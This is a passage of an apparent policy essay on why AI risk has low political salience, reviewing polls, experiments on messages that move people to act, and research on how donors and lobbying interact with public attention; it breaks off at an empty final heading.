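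Many people seem to believe AI executives' warnings about the technology. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a September Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that it could destroy humanity. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings. The timing suggests that the warnings increased worry, although it may already have been growing. However, Gallup's September poll showed that people who believed the warnings didn't make AI a priority.

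Fear about AI's effect on work is common but diffuse. Most people who lose a job can't be sure that AI was the reason, and Blue Rose found that respondents worried more about young people's prospects than about their own households. Niquette and Cook (2025), in *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried*, compare AI to free trade, which economists expected to bring long-run benefits but millions of voters came to blame for their losses. If the comparison holds, jobs could become a much bigger issue after large layoffs in particular towns or occupations. One of Trump's advisers told Niquette and Cook in late 2025 that worries about AI were focused more on electricity bills than on white-collar jobs.

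**Electricity bills** have the strongest link to votes. According to Data Center Watch, which an AI intelligence company runs, local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of data center projects in the second quarter of 2025, more than in all earlier quarters since 2023 combined. In Lordstown, Ohio, the mayor said that whether candidates opposed data centers had decided four council races in November 2025. "I don't have the money to pay a bigger electric bill," a 78-year-old retiree told the council. Niquette and Cook also report that anger over household electricity costs helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey that month.

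A bill comes every month, it affects the voter personally, and a zoning board can do something about a data center.

**AI incidents.** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tracks news reports of harm or near-harm from AI, and by mid-May 2026 its monitor listed about 14,900 incidents and hazards. Coverage of them seems to have grown, but it has shrunk as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and synthetic media. Some themes gained coverage relative to others, some came and went, and some declined.

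Very few of these incidents come close to meeting Birkland's definition of a focusing event. With thousands on the list, they aren't rare, and many of the victims have no common link, such as living in the same place. When a company finds that its own system has misbehaved and publishes an account months later, there is also no moment when the event surprises policymakers and the public together. Such disclosures may matter a great deal to regulators even if most voters don't notice them.

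**Politicians' cues.** Politicians have given voters few clear cues on AI. Trump spent 2025 promoting AI alongside technology executives, while his former strategist Steve Bannon devoted a podcast episode that November to its dangers. Democrats who won governorships promised to protect households from the cost of data centers, but another Trump adviser told Niquette and Cook that neither party had a thought-out AI strategy. In December Trump signed an order to limit state AI laws. In *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) thought that the order had defined the sides in a political fight, but the following July about half of adults told Pew that they still agreed with neither party on AI.

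Clearer cues from politicians would probably draw more attention to AI, since reporters cover what candidates argue about, but they could also divide the public. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, cites climate change, where much of the American public grew more sceptical even as scientists came to agree. Its author hopes to persuade people about AI before their views harden along party lines.

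### Did prices and the Iran war crowd AI out?

In 2026 voters had other worries besides AI. Prices dominated polls on priorities, and the war with Iran moved up Gallup's list that spring.

There is little sign that either took attention away from AI, which few people had been naming before. AI's share of the news stayed at around 10% through June, so the war did not draw attention away from AI the way COVID-19 drew it away from climate change on Facebook.

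Prices and the war may instead have stopped AI from rising. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the same year without them. A distinction Zhu borrowed from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk helps explain how it might work. People deal first with problems that affect them directly, and have only a little "surplus compassion" left for the rest. Grocery prices are a direct problem for nearly everyone, while AI still isn't for most people. What people fear can also differ greatly from what they prioritize. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans in an October 2026 Chapman University survey were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. Yet in Echelon's May poll, about ten times as many voters had chosen the cost of living as had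 chosen AI.

News about AI may even add to concern about prices. In Zhu's data, coverage of the war and the deficit made people more worried about the recession. A story about a data center pushing up electricity bills could likewise give readers one more reason to answer "cost of living".

### Does AI fit Downs's cycle?

Recent years seem to fit Downs's stages. The alarm came in 2023, along with confidence that summits and new institutes could manage the problem. In early 2025 governments decided that caution might slow growth and lose them a lead over China, and they talked less about safety. Downs's point about surviving institutions also seems to fit, since the British and American AI safety institutes outlasted the change of mood, though both dropped "safety" from their names.

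This describes governments and some of the press better than it describes voters. Downs was writing about problems that suddenly become a leading public concern, and AI was far from being one in the Gallup polls from late 2025 and 2026. It may still be in the pre-problem stage, in which experts are alarmed but most people are paying attention to other things. If so, public interest in AI risk never rose very far, so it hasn't faded.

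AI also meets only some of Downs's conditions for a cycle. Its present harms fall on a minority, such as people who live near data centers or have lost work to automation, while many users and some very powerful companies benefit. But AI stays interesting because it keeps producing new abilities and disputes, whereas poverty and poor public transport look much the same from year to year. Extinction would affect everyone, though nobody is suffering from it now.

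AI coverage fell for about eight years after 1987, and people who expect interest to fade can point to that decline. But it came when the technology disappointed, and AI has since become part of ordinary life. Sanders and Schneier argue that its political salience will grow to match the money behind it and its effects on society. The steady 10% of news coverage over 18 months partly supports them, since a passing scare would normally have lost some coverage in that time.

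But attention to a technology is different from attention to its risks. The drivers Downs described used their cars every day, which made them less willing to give anything up for cleaner air. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work may likewise read about AI all the time and still oppose a rule that would make the chatbot slower or more expensive. Daily use could keep AI in the news indefinitely without making voters demand anything. Political pressure is more likely where people live with AI's drawbacks every day while others get the benefits. Residents near a data center often feel they are in this position.

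### Does it take a disaster?

Some people who work on AI policy use the term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough to make extreme countermeasures possible, though not inevitable. Examples include strict national regulation or an agreement between countries to limit AI training. The concern has to exist among the people whose support the measure needs. Company leaders might be enough for a deal between laboratories, while a national law might need officials and perhaps the public too. The cause could be anything, including a book or a slow build-up of evidence, whereas a "warning shot" is an early accident that alerts people to a larger danger. A risk awareness moment may never happen, especially if AI advances faster than public opinion.

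Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, said he worried that only a crisis would raise AI's salience. The *Exxon Valdez* spill, a disaster people could see, did more to change the law than Three Mile Island did, which supports his view. So does the recovery in climate sharing during the 2020 wildfires.

Other cases show that attention can rise without a sudden disaster. Downs observed that attitudes to the environment had changed much faster than the environment itself. Abortion became a priority for many more Americans after a court ruling. COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition because experts had expected a pandemic, it spread over months, and it was not confined to one place. Yet DeLeo and colleagues, who studied mentions of infectious diseases in *The New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020, concluded that the pandemic had a profound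 effect on both. They also cite swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, when case counts rose so quickly that the statistics had much the same effect as a sudden shock. Monthly employment figures might have a similar effect if AI caused rapid job losses.

All of these except the change in environmental attitudes involved real harm or a real loss of rights. The evidence that a scare alone is enough is weaker. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* credits the early behaviour of Bing's chatbot with making some sceptics take AI risk more seriously, and names two people whose views had recently shifted, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the podcast host Russ Roberts. But Marcus mostly blamed the rush to release products, and Roberts had just interviewed a guest who explained the risks well. The paper acknowledges that it is not based on a systematic review, and two public intellectuals are a poor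 sample of the electorate.

A disaster might also fail to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings get enormous attention but seldom change policy, because opponents fill the debate with their own account of the problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) found that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after a focusing event. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that a single event seldom creates an opportunity to change policy, and that experience of the same problem usually has to build up first. An AI accident in 2027 would then be more likely to change policy if voters and officials could connect it to earlier, smaller accidents.

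Waiting for a disaster to prompt action may also leave too little time to prevent extinction. An AI system able to cause a disaster large enough to frighten a whole country might be only a few steps from one that people could not control, and laws can take a long time to pass even after a disaster. Congress took more than a year to pass an oil spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, though it had been considering the subject for well over a decade.

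## Which messages about AI risk move people to act?

Messages about jobs, children or the environment seem to give people more reason to act on AI than messages about extinction, although warnings of extinction make people think AI is more dangerous. The evidence is limited because most experiments have asked people what they believe or would do, and few have measured what they did. In one experiment, the same message made people more likely to want government action on AI but less willing to sign a petition about it. None of these experiments tested whether a message makes AI matter more to how someone votes.

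### Warnings about extinction

Some critics of extinction warnings say the warnings distract the public from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments during 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second recruited equal numbers of Americans and Britons. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about existential threats, another read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was and how serious it would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

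The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms did not reliably fall. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. That effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

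People can worry about both extinction and bias from AI. But the critics' complaint is partly about attention, which ratings test poorly because they don't make people choose. A newspaper that runs a story on extinction has less room for a story on bias. Hoes and Gilardi also included a petition as an outcome, but the results in their article concern what people believed about AI.

A live talk may also change minds, at least briefly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event where Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered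 both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median overstates the change because people chose from wide bands. It jumped a whole band, while the average rose from about 50% to 57% and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, while none of the ten self-described experts did, and two experts lowered theirs. There was no control group, the speaker was one of the two researchers, and people who choose to spend an evening on human extinction are not typical. The researchers didn't ask whether anyone planned to act on the risk.

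### Which harms do people say would move them?

Some campaigners think the public needs to hear about harms closer to home. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which messages would make people most likely to take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans using MaxDiff, the forced-choice method from de la Fuente's survey, and gave each respondent 15 sets of four messages.

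Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the wording mattered little. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about mental health also did badly, but mostly because of one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

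Trippenbach and colleagues propose that the extinction messages failed because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with something unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't measure any of them. A simpler possible explanation is that most people don't expect extinction, as The Argument's poll suggests.

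MaxDiff also gives only a ranking. Without a control group, it can't show whether a message persuades many people or very few, whatever its rank. Focus groups raised a further doubt about messages on jobs, because participants cared a great deal about work but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

People can also be wrong about what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* quotes Shreedhar, a researcher whose team asked people which style of climate message was most likely to get them to act. People preferred polite, gentle wording. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities, in which urgent messages that told people what to do worked better. If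 AI is similar, a message that survey respondents call compelling could still fail as an ad.

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action in a preregistered trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index seems to be relative, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so the 14 for extinction probably doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. The trial also included a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed.

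That rate is high, but it came from people who had just read about AI harms in a study. Social Change Lab's funding proposal for its message experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Manifund), had warned that messages that work in controlled settings might not mobilise people outside them.

Messages about extinction did poorly in both the American and British tests, but those about jobs won in the United States and came well behind those about the environment in Britain. One reason may be that the American test had no environmental theme. The British trial did not treat children's use of AI companions as a separate harm, so it can't confirm that children are a strong theme. The news may also affect people's responses. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in written answers during the week when a scandal over fake nude images made by the chatbot Grok was at its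 height.

### How a message can win support and lose signatures

A message can make more people want the government to act on AI and still produce fewer signatures than no message at all. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. A campaign group that tests only whether a message changes opinions could therefore spend its budget on one that reduces signatures.

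Participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a made-up politician, or no statement if they were in the control group. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and said in the balanced one that the future was uncertain and could bring both. None of the statements was about extinction. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons. Afterwards they could choose none or one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

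The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The balanced statement increased support for political intervention but made people less willing to sign a petition. Of every 1,000 people who read nothing, about 640 wanted politicians to intervene and 450 were willing to sign. Of every 1,000 who read the statement, about 680 wanted politicians to intervene and 415 were willing to sign.

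This can happen because saying that politicians should intervene commits a person to nothing in particular, while signing a petition means publicly backing a specific position. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear view of AI's effects beforehand. Someone like that might read that AI will both destroy and create jobs, decide that the government ought to do something, and feel less sure than before which petition is right. This is only a guess, since the experiment did not include a question about their reasons.

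The results support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, which says that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation. The pessimistic statement didn't significantly change willingness to sign, and almost all of the loss from the balanced statement came from the pro-AI petition, where willingness to sign fell by 3.4 points. That loss wouldn't matter to a group campaigning to protect workers. The pessimistic statement would be more disappointing for such a group, because it won the most support for intervention but didn't detectably increase signatures.

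About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on the website. Battiston and colleagues could not match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows only how the statements affected what people said. The survey's design probably explains some of the gap, since the link to the petition appeared only on the final screen. Still, testing messages by asking people only whether they would sign could overstate the number of signatures more than tenfold.

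### Persuading people and getting them to sign

The techniques that win support may also differ from those that get signatures. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults talked to an AI chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot tried to get most of them to sign a real petition, on causes such as electoral reform, trees and child poverty. The rest talked to it about something unrelated. None of the petitions was about AI risk in general, though one opposed facial recognition. A signature counted only if the person entered a name and email address and submitted the form.

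The persuasive chatbot conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. The second experiment also compared eight strategies. Giving people facts and evidence was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it was the worst way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the chatbot combine all the approaches added 23.7.

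Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing. They compared only eight strategies, whose effects on signing were fairly similar, so they could have missed a real link. Facts still got many people to sign, but a campaign that chose its strategy by opinion scores alone could easily have picked the one that got the fewest signatures.

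The conversations increased support mainly among people who had not backed the cause before, but increased signing mainly among people who already had. Most Americans are already worried about AI, so if the same pattern holds for AI, a campaign might get more signatures by giving worried people something specific to do than by arguing again that AI is dangerous. Whether campaigners should try to make AI more salient at all is a separate dispute.

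Signing an online petition is a small act, and Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants for their time. A campaign first has to get people's attention, which may be harder than persuading them.

### From a single message to a campaign

Nearly all of these results come from people who encountered a message once and answered questions immediately afterwards. A real campaign repeats its message for months, which might strengthen or weaken the effect. The effect of a single message may not last. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their participants about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on what people wanted from government. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, so participants had other major political news to think about.

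Most participants also heard no reply to the message they were given. In an election, voters who see an ad about AI taking jobs may also see one about AI curing diseases or beating China. In Battiston's experiment, reading the optimistic statement made people 2.3 points less willing to sign the pessimistic petition than reading nothing, which suggests a reply could have some effect. But nobody read both statements, so the experiment can't show which would have had more influence on someone who did. At the Harvard event, the moderator did put counterarguments to Soares, but everyone in the room heard them, so their effect can't be separated from that of the talk.

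A larger gap in the evidence is whether messages about AI risk change how people vote. Someone can sign a petition about AI and then choose a candidate entirely on the price of groceries. Hoes and Gilardi measured how important people thought other social issues were, but not whether any of those issues would count for less when people voted. To find out, a researcher could show people a message about AI and, a few weeks later, ask them to pick their top priority from a fixed list of issues. The researcher could also ask them to choose between a candidate they agree with on AI and one they agree with on prices. If the message had made AI more salient, more people would pick AI from the list, and more would accept a worse match on prices to get a better one on AI.

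### Reports from the field

Reports from canvassers and petition organisers describe people who are not taking part in a study, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiments. *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* is an account by a volunteer for Alex Bores, who had made AI safety part of his platform in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Over about five shifts, the volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. A conversation counted as persuasive if the volunteer thought the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores, and if the voter took a leaflet or left contact details.

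There was no comparison group, and the volunteer judged their own conversations. *Gears for political races* reports that canvassers asked how many people they persuade in an hour give an off-the-cuff answer closer to one. That is also a guess, and may use a stricter standard, but it shows that estimates can vary a lot depending on who makes them. The volunteer had also done about 160 hours of canvassing since 2020, and may just be good at it.

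It is also unclear what the voters were agreeing with. The volunteer talked about losing control of AI and did not dwell on everyone dying, to avoid putting people off. One reader replied that most people would take "loss of control" to mean that companies, employers and governments use AI in ways ordinary people can't influence. If so, some of these conversations may have been persuasive because the volunteer and the voter meant different things by the phrase. Such a conversation could still win Bores a vote, but it would not show that the voter cared about extinction.

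Misunderstandings like this can also distort survey results. For *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI*, an interviewer and two friends questioned 101 people face to face in New York and New Jersey. Of the 96 who gave an opinion on superhuman AI, only two wanted companies to develop it under current rules or as fast as possible. But some people who said they hated AI answered "much less likely" when asked whether they would be more likely to vote for a politician who favoured limits on developing more powerful AI. They seemed to have heard "more powerful AI" and missed the word "limits". The interviewer began saying the phrase twice, and also admitted to choosing which answers to offer people based on what they had already said.

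Petitions at least record something people did. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, a petition to Senate leaders from the autumn of 2026, collected more than 29,000 signatures. This shows that an extinction message can get signatures, but not that it did better than another message would have, because Care2 offered no version about jobs or children. The petition also followed a burst of news about warnings from inside the AI industry, and it gives no count of the people who saw it and didn't sign.

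Political ads would be easier to test properly because a campaign can show different versions to randomly chosen groups and count how many people in each group sign up, as Shreedhar and her colleagues did for climate change. No one seems to have published a similar trial of ads about AI.

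## Does public attention weaken the power of money?

Public attention usually makes it riskier for a politician to side with donors and lobbyists, but it doesn't guarantee that the public gets its way. Policy tends to follow opinion more closely on issues that voters care about. But donors and lobbyists win less often on little-noticed issues than many people assume, and companies have won some fights that drew national attention.

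### Why the losing side wants an audience

Schattschneider (1957), in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, argued that the outcome of a conflict often depends on who joins it. When a third party enters a fight between two others, the balance changes, whatever the third party does. The side that is ahead therefore tries to keep the matter private, while the side that is behind appeals to the government or the public. In the towing contract example, the residents who filled the council meeting were the third party.

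Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics, and said that such a thing could not be proved. He also warned that the side that wants an audience may lose it to a bigger conflict on an unrelated subject.

The economist Mancur Olson explained why the public rarely gets involved on its own. Suppose a rule would save ten million households $10 a year each and cost five companies $20 million a year each. The households would gain as much in total as the companies would lose. But hardly anyone will spend an evening campaigning to save $10, especially since a household gets the saving whether it helps or not. By contrast, each company has $20 million at stake and only four others to coordinate with.

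Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson thought they did so mainly by offering members something besides lobbying, as the American Medical Association did by giving doctors journals and help with malpractice suits. His argument about business applied to single industries with few firms, lobbying on matters that concern them much more than anyone else. He didn't think business as a whole was unusually powerful.

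Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, explains that this implies lawmakers would tend to neglect clean air, because millions of people would each gain a little from it while a fairly small number of companies would bear most of the cost. Yet Congress passed a far-reaching Clean Air Act in 1970, during the surge of interest in pollution that Downs described.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the kind of politics a proposal produces depends on who it burdens and who it benefits. This table shows his four types of politics, with examples from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a page of notes on Stanford University's website.

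| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (river and harbor projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Lobbyists succeed most easily in client politics, because the winners are organised and the losers barely notice their losses. A safety rule for AI companies would mostly be entrepreneurial politics, since a few firms would pay and nearly everyone would benefit. To pass, it needs an "entrepreneur", such as a legislator or campaigner who gets the public interested. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson was classifying changes in policy. Two proposals about AI can therefore belong in different categories. Approving a data center, for example, burdens a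 fairly small number of neighbours, who know who they are and can organise.

According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson thought it was misguided to claim that regulators always end up serving the industries they regulate, a theory known as capture. In the late 1970s, he sent students to test the theory by studying government agencies.

### Quiet politics and its critics

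Culpepper's theory of quiet politics is that organised business loses influence over an issue as voters start to care about it. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on corporate control, including hostile takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. A hostile takeover is one that a company's managers oppose, so the rules matter a great deal to managers but hardly at all to most voters. Managers usually got what they wanted. In the Netherlands they dominated a committee on the subject. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, the committee's results suited the managers' top priority, which was keeping their takeover defences.

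Culpepper attributes managers' influence over takeover law to their superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, more than to campaign donations. Few politicians understand takeover law, and governments want companies to do well, so they ask managers what the rules should be. A ban on donations would leave much of this influence intact. The same may be true of AI, because the companies a government might regulate have much of the technical knowledge it would need.

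Culpepper contrasts takeovers with executive pay in a chapter called *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*. Pay concerns the same managers, but voters find it easy to understand and get angry about. Morgan and Ibsen (2021) describe a Swiss example in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the public learned how much managers earned even when their companies failed. Campaigners launched an initiative against "fat-cat" salaries in 2006. Business opposed it, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

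Morgan and Ibsen argue that politics has become much noisier since the mid-2000s, the period most of Culpepper's evidence comes from. Populist parties attack experts and closed-door deals, and an issue can go from minor to dominant within a few years. In March 2014, 13% of British adults listed Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, although large financial and manufacturing companies wanted it to stay.

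Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, replied that quiet politics was "alive and well". Public attention to one issue can leave others unwatched. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's government campaigned loudly on nationalism and put punishing taxes on foreign banks, but its quiet bargains with German carmakers survived. Culpepper accepted that populism had weakened some of business's advantages, since expertise is less useful when voters distrust experts. He worried more about the news media, because voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are watching, which is less likely if different groups see entirely different news.

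### When does a candidate side with a donor?

A simple model, whose numbers are all invented, illustrates how a candidate might weigh a donor against voters. It assumes that the candidate wants only to be elected. This is close to public choice theory as Wansley (2015) summarises it, in which legislators seek re-election and interest groups offer them votes and the means to get more votes.

The candidate takes the donor's side if:

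m > N × d × s

Here m is the number of votes the donor's money brings, and N is the number of voters. The term d is the net share of voters who disagree with the donor (the share who disagree minus the share who agree), and s is the share of those voters who would switch their vote over the issue.

In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 75% disagree with the donor and 15% agree, so d is 0.6. The donor's money would bring the candidate 3,000 votes. Opponents of the donor outnumber supporters by 180,000, so the candidate breaks even if 3,000 of those 180,000 would switch, which makes s about 1.7%.

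| Share who would switch (s) | Votes lost by siding with the donor | Votes gained from the money | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 900 | 3,000 | The donor's side |
| 1.7% | About 3,000 | 3,000 | About even |
| 5% | 9,000 | 3,000 | The voters' side |

At the break-even point, the 3,000 people who would switch their votes are only 1% of the electorate. A small group that cares a lot can therefore change a candidate's position, even if the other 99% would never switch over the issue.

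In this model, donors also gain from keeping s low. If s rises to 5%, the donor has to find three times as many votes to win the candidate back, and each extra vote probably costs more than the last. It may be much cheaper to keep the subject technical, or to have a committee settle it, so that s never reaches 1.7%.

Polls about voters' priorities don't measure s directly. About 2% of American voters call AI the country's biggest issue, but some of them would stick with their party anyway, and some may agree with the donor. A voter who ranks AI fifth might still switch over it if the candidates seemed alike on everything else. Candidates have to guess at s, and they may guess too low if they share the view of most congressional staff that AI isn't among voters' top issues.

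A single value for s also hides differences in how much each side cares. Suppose 80% of the 300,000 voters disagree with the donor and 1% of them would switch, while 20% agree and 6% of them would switch. The majority could take away 2,400 votes and the minority 3,600, so the minority would win even if the donor spent nothing.

American trade policy towards Cuba may be an example of a small group with strong feelings beating a well-organised industry. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) reports that farm groups lobbied for years to sell more food there. Many Cuban Americans fiercely opposed any help to Fidel Castro's government, and they had political influence in Florida, which could decide a presidential election. Presidents of both parties left the embargo largely in place.

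Finally, the model assumes that the candidate's opponent disagrees with the donor. If both candidates take the donor's side, voters who care about the issue have no one to switch to. This gives donors a reason to support both. The blog Astral Codex Ten, citing unnamed political consultants, reports that most industry groups give to both candidates in close races and to the incumbent in safe ones.

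### How single-issue donors deter politicians

A donor can also punish politicians who oppose it, and the threat alone may change what they do. This method depends on the difference between direct donations and super PAC spending. A donor may give a candidate only a limited amount, about $7,000 according to Astral Codex Ten, and the candidate decides how to spend it. A donor can spend any amount through a super PAC, but the candidate has no say in how that money is used.

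Candidates prefer direct donations, which they control, but these are harder to raise. A billionaire can give a candidate no more than $7,000 directly, and it takes 280 donations of $25 to match that. The groups best placed to provide direct donations have thousands of committed, fairly well-off supporters. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AIPAC, a pro-Israel group, which also spends heavily against politicians who oppose it. According to the blog, the threat of such spending is enough to stop many politicians from opposing the group.

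Even politicians in safe seats want direct donations, because they can pass the money to colleagues and their party and get support for leadership posts in return. A donation can therefore influence a politician even if it brings no votes, which the model leaves out.

Independent spending is better suited to threats, and donors often have good reason to leave their own issue out of the ads. If most voters favour regulating an industry, an ad accusing a candidate of wanting to regulate it could win her votes, and would draw more attention to the issue. An ad about her character avoids both problems. In California's 2024 Senate primary, a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $10 million on ads attacking Katie Porter, a critic of the industry, over claims that she had mistreated her staff. She came third, though she might have lost anyway. Astral Codex Ten predicted that a super PAC backed by AI investors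 would copy the approach.

Threats are especially useful in primaries because many politicians hold seats that the other party has no chance of winning, so they need to fear only a challenger from their own party.

Legislators who face such a threat have a version of Olson's problem. If a donor could afford to attack five of 200 legislators and all 200 defied it, each would have a 2.5% chance of being attacked. But a legislator who defied it alone would almost certainly be attacked, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Public attention could help by giving many legislators a reason to defy the donor at the same time.

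The evidence that these threats work is weak. Astral Codex Ten's account relies on consultants who may benefit if donors and politicians believe that spending decides elections. Politicians may also keep quiet about an issue because they never cared about it.

Experiments suggest that campaigns persuade far fewer people in general elections than politicians seem to fear. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, including nine new ones. Its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate Americans chose. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls or visits, and few tested the television ads that super PACs often buy, so the estimate is less certain for those ads. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measure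 contests, where voters can't rely on party labels.

If so, m may be close to zero in many general elections, and it would take very few angry voters to outweigh it. Politicians who side with donors anyway may overestimate the effect of ads. They may also worry about a primary, or want the money for something other than votes.

### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner and colleagues ran one of the best tests of whether money gets results in Washington. Most research on lobbying covers famous disputes, so they chose lobbyists at random, giving the most active organisations a higher chance of selection, and asked what each had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees that clinical social workers could charge in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

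The richer side won about half the time. Where the two sides could be compared, the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47% of issues, and the side that spent more on lobbying won on 52%. Across all eight kinds of resource studied, including members and allies in government, the figure ranged from 45% to 56%, never significantly different from 50%.

One reason is that rich groups often face other rich groups. Another is that coalitions include both rich and poor groups. In a dispute over cheap AIDS drugs for Africa, the drug companies' trade association faced ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. But ACT UP had many allies and the drug companies had few, so the two sides were much closer in resources than the two groups were.

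Only 19 of the 98 issues had a very large gap in resources. On 12 of these, the richer side wanted to change policy, and it got a change on five (42%), about the same as the rate for all 98 issues. On the other seven, the richer side wanted to keep existing policy, and it succeeded on six. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that money is more useful for blocking a change than for winning one.

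Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated the effect of resources with other factors held constant. A side defending existing policy had a 76% chance of success within two years if its resources, relative to its opponents', were at the 20th percentile, and a 94% chance if they were at the 80th. For a side seeking change, the chances were 17% and 32%. Both effects were weaker after four years. The president's position mattered more. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was.

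The study probably understates the influence of money. Existing policy already reflects decades of lobbying, and a group that keeps an issue off the agenda would not appear in the sample. Donors can also affect how hard a politician works for a policy, which voting records don't show. One lobbyist described an ally in Congress who voted as the lobbyist wanted but wouldn't press his colleagues to do the same, because he wanted to raise money from business, particularly high-tech companies.

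Baumgartner and colleagues found little correlation between attention to an issue and policy change (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, neither significant). But this is a poor test of Culpepper's theory. They measured attention from the media and government, and voters may have had other priorities. They also measured whether policy changed rather than who won. If public anger stopped a change that an industry wanted, they would have recorded high attention and no change.

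### Does policy follow opinion more closely when people care?

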